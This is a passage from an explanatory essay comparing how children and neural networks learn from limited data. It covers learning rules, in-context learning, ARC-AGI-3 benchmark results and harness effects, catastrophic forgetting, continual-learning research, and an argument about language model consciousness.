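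According to Knoche, biologically plausible learning rules haven't outperformed backpropagation because their designers wanted rules that would work in living tissue, where signals are noisy and no central controller can coordinate billions of cells. A computer chip has no such limits, so designing a rule around them brings no benefit there and usually has drawbacks. Some rules have to run the network many times before every change to the weights, others need helper networks, and several work less well as networks grow. Gwern similarly argues that every biologically plausible rule proposed since 1949 has done worse than backpropagation or, at best, about as well.

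This record is good evidence against the learning rules people have proposed, but weaker evidence about the brain, because nobody knows what rule the brain follows. Researchers also judge new rules largely by whether they match backpropagation on tasks that often provide plenty of data, and engineers have spent decades refining backpropagation for those tasks. A rule that was slower but learned more from each example could look like a failure on those tests.

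Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, said in 2023 that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us". Gwern notes that a model like GPT-3 can memorise whole pages after training on them once, which almost nobody can do without special techniques. People remember less of what they read but often generalise from it better. If the brain does have a better learning rule, it probably helps people work out more from each example rather than remember more of it.

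### Gwern's catapult

Gwern suggests that this forgetfulness may be a clue. He proposes that the brain is an enormous network that learns from a small but varied set of experiences, with a very high learning rate and strong pressure against memorising. In his account, each experience changes the network so much that it soon loses the details. Eventually it reaches a general solution that fits all its experiences, which it could not have found in small steps. He calls this "catapulting".

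Training a network is like rolling a ball over hilly ground, where lower places mean better predictions. Small steps take the ball down into the nearest narrow hole, which might represent a memorised answer. Large steps throw it out of narrow holes until it settles in a broad valley, where small changes in the weights do little harm. Engineers have seen related effects, such as grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones for a long time, then learns the general rule.

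A network trained this way would perform poorly until late in its training and would remember few individual examples. Gwern thinks this could explain why adults forget most of their early childhood and why children say so many strange things. It would also fit the accelerating returns that Frank found in children's word learning, although Frank's data have other explanations.

Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely". He suggests testing it by training networks with several trillion weights for relatively few steps, using a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, then checking whether they generalise unusually well on arithmetic, small images and deliberately misleading examples.

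Mandal and colleagues' system shares some of these features, including a network that is large for its data, strong weight decay and a learning rate that goes up and down, but it didn't make the kind of leap Gwern has in mind. For the same number of passes, an ordinary ensemble reduced the data needed by a factor of about 10 and theirs by about 12, and their other changes may account for some of the difference. However, their network had only about 18 weights per token, ten thousand times fewer than the brain's estimated synapses per token, and it went over its text hundreds of times instead of taking a few large steps.

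## Can a trained language model learn new things as a child does?

Most experiments on data efficiency start with a network whose weights are random. A six-year-old learning a card game already has six years of experience, so some researchers think it is fairer to compare a child with a trained model. The measure is then how many examples or attempts each needs to learn something new to both. This comparison leaves out the data used to acquire the starting knowledge, and the model needed far more text than the child did. But if trained models also learned new things slowly, a lack of earlier learning could no longer explain the slowness.

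### A new notation

Suppose someone writes down their working hours in their own shorthand, and tells a language model that "M9+2" means Monday from 9 to 11 and "T14+1" means Tuesday from 2 to 3 in the afternoon. If they then ask about "F16+3", a current model will answer that it means Friday from 4 to 7. The model can do this after two examples because it already knows the days of the week, the 24-hour clock and how to add.

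This is in-context learning. Attention lets the network use the two examples as it computes its answer. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic identified a simple mechanism that contributes to this ability. Some parts of a transformer find an earlier place in the input where the current token appeared, and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. Others seem to match patterns that are similar but not identical. The examples leave the network's weights unchanged and affect only its activations, the temporary numbers its units produce while processing an input.

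The shorthand is therefore gone when the next conversation begins, unless software puts the examples back into the input. Input length is also limited. Several leading models accept about a million tokens, or roughly 770,000 words, which is as much as Frank's typical child hears in six weeks. A child who learns a code from a friend can use it the following week without seeing the examples again, and gets quicker with practice. But children forget much of what they meet only once, as Vlach and Sandhofer's three-year-olds did.

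### People and transformers on the same lessons

In 2025, Jacques Pesnot Lerousseau and Christopher Summerfield gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same rule-learning task. Learners could answer a question by working out the rule from the examples on display or by remembering the answer from earlier in training. Both people and networks tended to memorise answers when trained on repeated examples, but tended to learn to use the rule, which they could apply to new questions, when the examples varied. Training on a balanced mix of repeated and varied examples produced both abilities.

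Arithmetic lessons would probably work in a similar way. A pupil who sees the same ten sums every day may memorize the answers, while one who sees a thousand different sums has to learn to add. In the study, the order of the lessons mattered only for people, who did better when the varied examples came first. So people and transformers respond alike to what they are taught, but people seem to carry over a way of approaching the task that transformers don't. The study doesn't show that they learn equally fast, because the adults had decades of prior experience and the networks had none.

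In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni compared people and a transformer more directly. They invented small languages in which a word might stand for a coloured circle or for an instruction such as "repeat three times". After a few examples, people translated new phrases correctly about 80% of the time. A standard transformer did about as well and made some of the same mistakes, but only after training on many thousands of other invented languages. Like the toddlers who were taught to notice shape, it had learned how to learn one kind of thing, and a standard architecture was enough for that with the right training.

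### Games without instructions

In both experiments, the researchers chose the examples, whereas a toddler with a new toy has to find out what it does by trying things. Chollet (2026) introduced a test of this ability called ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that come without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover what the squares represent, what the actions do and how to win. The games use no language and, by design, require only the kind of core knowledge Spelke describes, such as an understanding of objects.

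The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula:

level score = (actions by a typical successful person ÷ actions by the AI)²

If the person needs 40 actions and the AI needs 80, the AI scores 25%. Later levels of a game count for more. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so the score measures how much experience of the game a player needed, regardless of how much computation it used.

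The foundation that runs the test recruited 458 members of the public and gave them one attempt at each game. At least two people solved each game, which is the basis for the claim that people can solve 100% of them. But most individuals did much worse. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on those games. A score of 100% therefore represents someone who finishes every level as efficiently as a typical person who completed it.

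When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common failure in which a model correctly noticed what an action did in one spot but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked. Scores rose within months.

| Model | With only the notes it chose to keep | With its earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
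| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December results | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December results | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December results | 70.3% | 100% |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the fullest account of the number of actions taken. With its reasoning preserved, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

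The table's two columns differ in the harness, the software that passes observations and moves between the game and the model. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises older material when the input gets too long. When OpenAI made these changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to its weights.

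*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The conclusion in the title seems too strong, because the second harness contained no information about the games, and a person playing them can remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Chollet takes a similar view in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepting general-purpose settings that anyone can use but ruling out software built for the test.

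Software of that second kind can teach a model how to investigate. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Two Claude models together reached 99%, with the second replaying any game on which the first had scored below 80%. Astra did some of this without such guidance. It took notes on the games in a compact code of its own, with entries like "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When the testers let it run programs, it wrote one to find routes through a maze, then added rules for fighting guards and a model of how patrols moved.

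These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that current models can learn only from huge amounts of data. A model with fixed weights can now discover the rules of a small unfamiliar world from less experience than a typical adult needs. Benson-Tilsen could say that the model only combines concepts it already has, but the adult players mostly do that too. The comparison is with adults, and nobody has published scores for children, who would presumably do worse.

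Practice may account for part of the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games was public, and could have trained it on similar ones. Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzles. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with familiar mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. The ARC games are also fully predictable and have a definite end, unlike most of what a child deals with. And companies publish little about the architecture of their leading models, so we can't tell from a high score which parts of the design made it possible.

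### Two speeds of memory

Playing a new game changes a child's brain but not Astra's weights. The brain seems to have a special arrangement for making such changes safely. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that people have two learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records individual episodes at once. The cortex slowly builds up general knowledge from many episodes.

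Suppose a child goes to two birthday parties. According to the theory, the hippocampus stores each party in a small, mostly separate group of cells, so the second memory doesn't overwrite the first. Later, especially during sleep, the hippocampus replays both parties to the cortex, mixed with other memories. Each replay changes the cortex slightly. The child eventually knows what birthday parties are like, but may forget who came to either one.

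Evidence for the theory came from Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953 to treat epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of events. He also lost memories from the years just before the operation but kept many older ones, as one would expect if the older ones had already moved to the cortex. Evidence for replay came in 1994, when Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had been active together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept.

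The cortex can sometimes learn quickly. Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats which flavour of food led to which place in an arena. The rats could then learn two new pairs in a single trial each. Two days later, the researchers damaged the rats' hippocampus, and the rats still remembered the new pairs. New information that fits an existing framework apparently reaches the cortex quickly, so how fast the brain learns depends partly on what it has already learned.

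A child can evidently learn a language and a good deal about the world even when the hippocampus, which stores episodes quickly, is badly impaired. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damaged hippocampi, one since birth and the others since the ages of four and nine. All three couldn't reliably remember what had happened that day or find their way around, yet they attended ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. Some of the hippocampus had survived in each case and may have helped. Still, these cases make it doubtful that a fast store of episodes is what lets children learn from so little data. The hippocampus looks more important for remembering single events.

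### How a network overwrites what it knew

McClelland and his co-authors were partly trying to explain why a brain would need two systems. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had trained a small network on sums that add one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on sums that add two. The network learned the new sums but quickly began getting the old ones wrong. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

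The cause is that the same weights store many different things. Take a tiny network that predicts whether an animal lays eggs from two features:

prediction = *a* × feathers + *b* × flies

Each feature is 1 if the animal has it and 0 if it doesn't, and the prediction should be 1 for an animal that lays eggs. Suppose training on sparrows has set both *a* and *b* to 0.5. The network correctly predicts 1 for a sparrow. For a penguin, which has feathers but doesn't fly, it predicts only 0.5.

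If the network now trains on penguins alone, *a* rises to 1. The weight *b* doesn't change, because penguins provide no information about it. The prediction for penguins is now correct, but the prediction for sparrows has gone up to 1.5, so training on penguins has made the network less accurate on sparrows.

The weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 would be right for both birds, and the network can find them if it alternates between the two. Correcting the sparrow error lowers *a* to 0.75 and *b* to 0.25, correcting the penguin error raises *a* to 1 again, and *b* keeps shrinking towards zero as the two alternate. The network learns the better rule that feathers predict eggs and flying doesn't matter. In the theory, the hippocampus mixes new memories with old ones for this reason.

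A child sees the same kitchen and hears the same common words every day, so everyday experience already mixes some old material with the new. That may be why Aw and colleagues' video network lost so little performance when it was trained on one child's recordings in order.

### Attempts at lasting learning

The simplest way to give a trained model a lasting memory is to leave its weights unchanged and store information elsewhere. Software can save notes or whole conversations and put the relevant parts back into the input later. This is safe because new notes can't damage the model's grammar, and people can read or delete them. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the best-paper prize in the 2026 ARC contest for a system that keeps a complete record of what a model saw and did and lets the model search it with code.

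Notes have limits, however, because the model has to record the right things and then find them again. With notes alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower than when the harness preserved its reasoning. Notes are also a poor way to store a skill. Someone can carry every rule of German grammar in a file and still speak German much worse than a person who has absorbed the rules.

Changing the weights could provide this kind of fluency, but forgetting is still a serious problem. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and others at Meta taught language models new facts, then tested them on general questions they could answer before. Ordinary fine-tuning cut their score on the old questions by 89%. Training only a small set of extra weights, the popular workaround, cut it by 71%. The researchers then added a memory layer to a network. The layer has a very large number of slots and uses only a few for each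 input. They updated only the slots that the new facts used much more heavily than other text did. This network learned as many new facts, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%.

This method resembles the hippocampus in storing different memories in mostly separate places. Other methods depend on what the model trains on. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found that a network could continue training on new text without losing much of what it had learned if 5% to 25% of the material came from the old text. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on other people's answers, even when both teach the new task equally well. A model that learns from its own attempts tends to change its existing behavior less. If the same is true of brains, a toddler who learns by trying things may also be protecting what she already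 knows.

A language model can write its own training material. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write out its implications and then train on what it had written. With the passage no longer in view, the model answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Pupils similarly remember more of a chapter after explaining it in their own words. But as the model trained on more passages one after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

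Some systems update their weights while in use. In 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues built a network that keeps training itself to predict the next token as it reads a long document. At 128,000 tokens, it used the long context about as well as a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times faster, but it was worse at retrieving exact details. It had compressed the document into its weights, somewhat as a reader remembers the gist. These weight changes help with the current document but do not accumulate from one document to the next. The same was true of the model that edited its own weights in November 2026.

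Engineers have greatly reduced forgetting in language models since 2024, and they have several ways to make a model retain what it reads. But these experiments involved a set of facts, a series of passages or a single long document. A child keeps learning for years, taking in speech, faces, games and manners at the same time, without anyone deciding which connections in the brain to protect.

### Design or deployment?

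Companies keep the weights of their commercial models fixed partly for business reasons. One copy of a model can serve millions of people at once, which becomes harder if each of them needs different weights. A model that learned from its users could repeat one customer's secrets to another. It could also learn bad behaviour. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and withdrew it within a day because it had begun to post abuse. A company that tests a model for safety before release would also have to keep testing it as it learned.

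The transformer's design allows training to continue. The algorithm that adjusted the weights last month would work just as well today, so a company could in principle train its model every night on that day's conversations. If lasting learning required only continued training, the difference between a model and a child would lie in how the model is deployed.

But researchers without customers also struggle to make networks learn for long without damage, which suggests there is also a technical obstacle. Some partial solutions work with an ordinary transformer, such as mixing in old text, having the model learn from its own attempts, and having it write its own study notes. Meta's memory layer changes the architecture in the narrow sense, and so would a separate fast store modelled on the hippocampus. The system also needs a way to decide what to keep and when to replay it, which is one function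 of the built-in controller that Dupoux and colleagues propose.

Lasting learning is the best candidate so far for an ability that children have and released models lack, and a new component might well be the neatest way to provide it. But the lack of this ability would not explain why models need so much more data than children. A model that could learn safely every night would still have needed trillions of words to reach its starting point. Children would still learn to talk from about 20 million words even if they remembered nothing new after the age of three.

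### Learning and consciousness

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a system that does not keep learning, such as a current language model with its fixed weights, is not conscious. His main premise is that a scientific theory of consciousness must be open to refutation and must do more than restate how a system behaves. A giant table that listed a language model's reply to every possible input would behave identically to the model. If a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table is not, Hoel considers it refuted, because the two provide the same evidence. If the theory has to classify both the same way, he considers it trivial, because it depends only on behaviour. He concludes that no acceptable theory could imply that the model is conscious. The argument does not apply to a brain, because a brain keeps changing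 as it learns, so a fixed table of its present responses would soon be wrong.

The best reply is that a larger table could match a learning brain for a lifetime without changing. It would list a person's response to every possible history of experience, and it would be finite because lives are finite. If being replaceable by a table rules out consciousness in language models, it seems to rule it out in people too. Hoel says a language model is much closer to its table than a brain is, but it isn't clear why closeness should matter in an argument about what could be substituted in principle.
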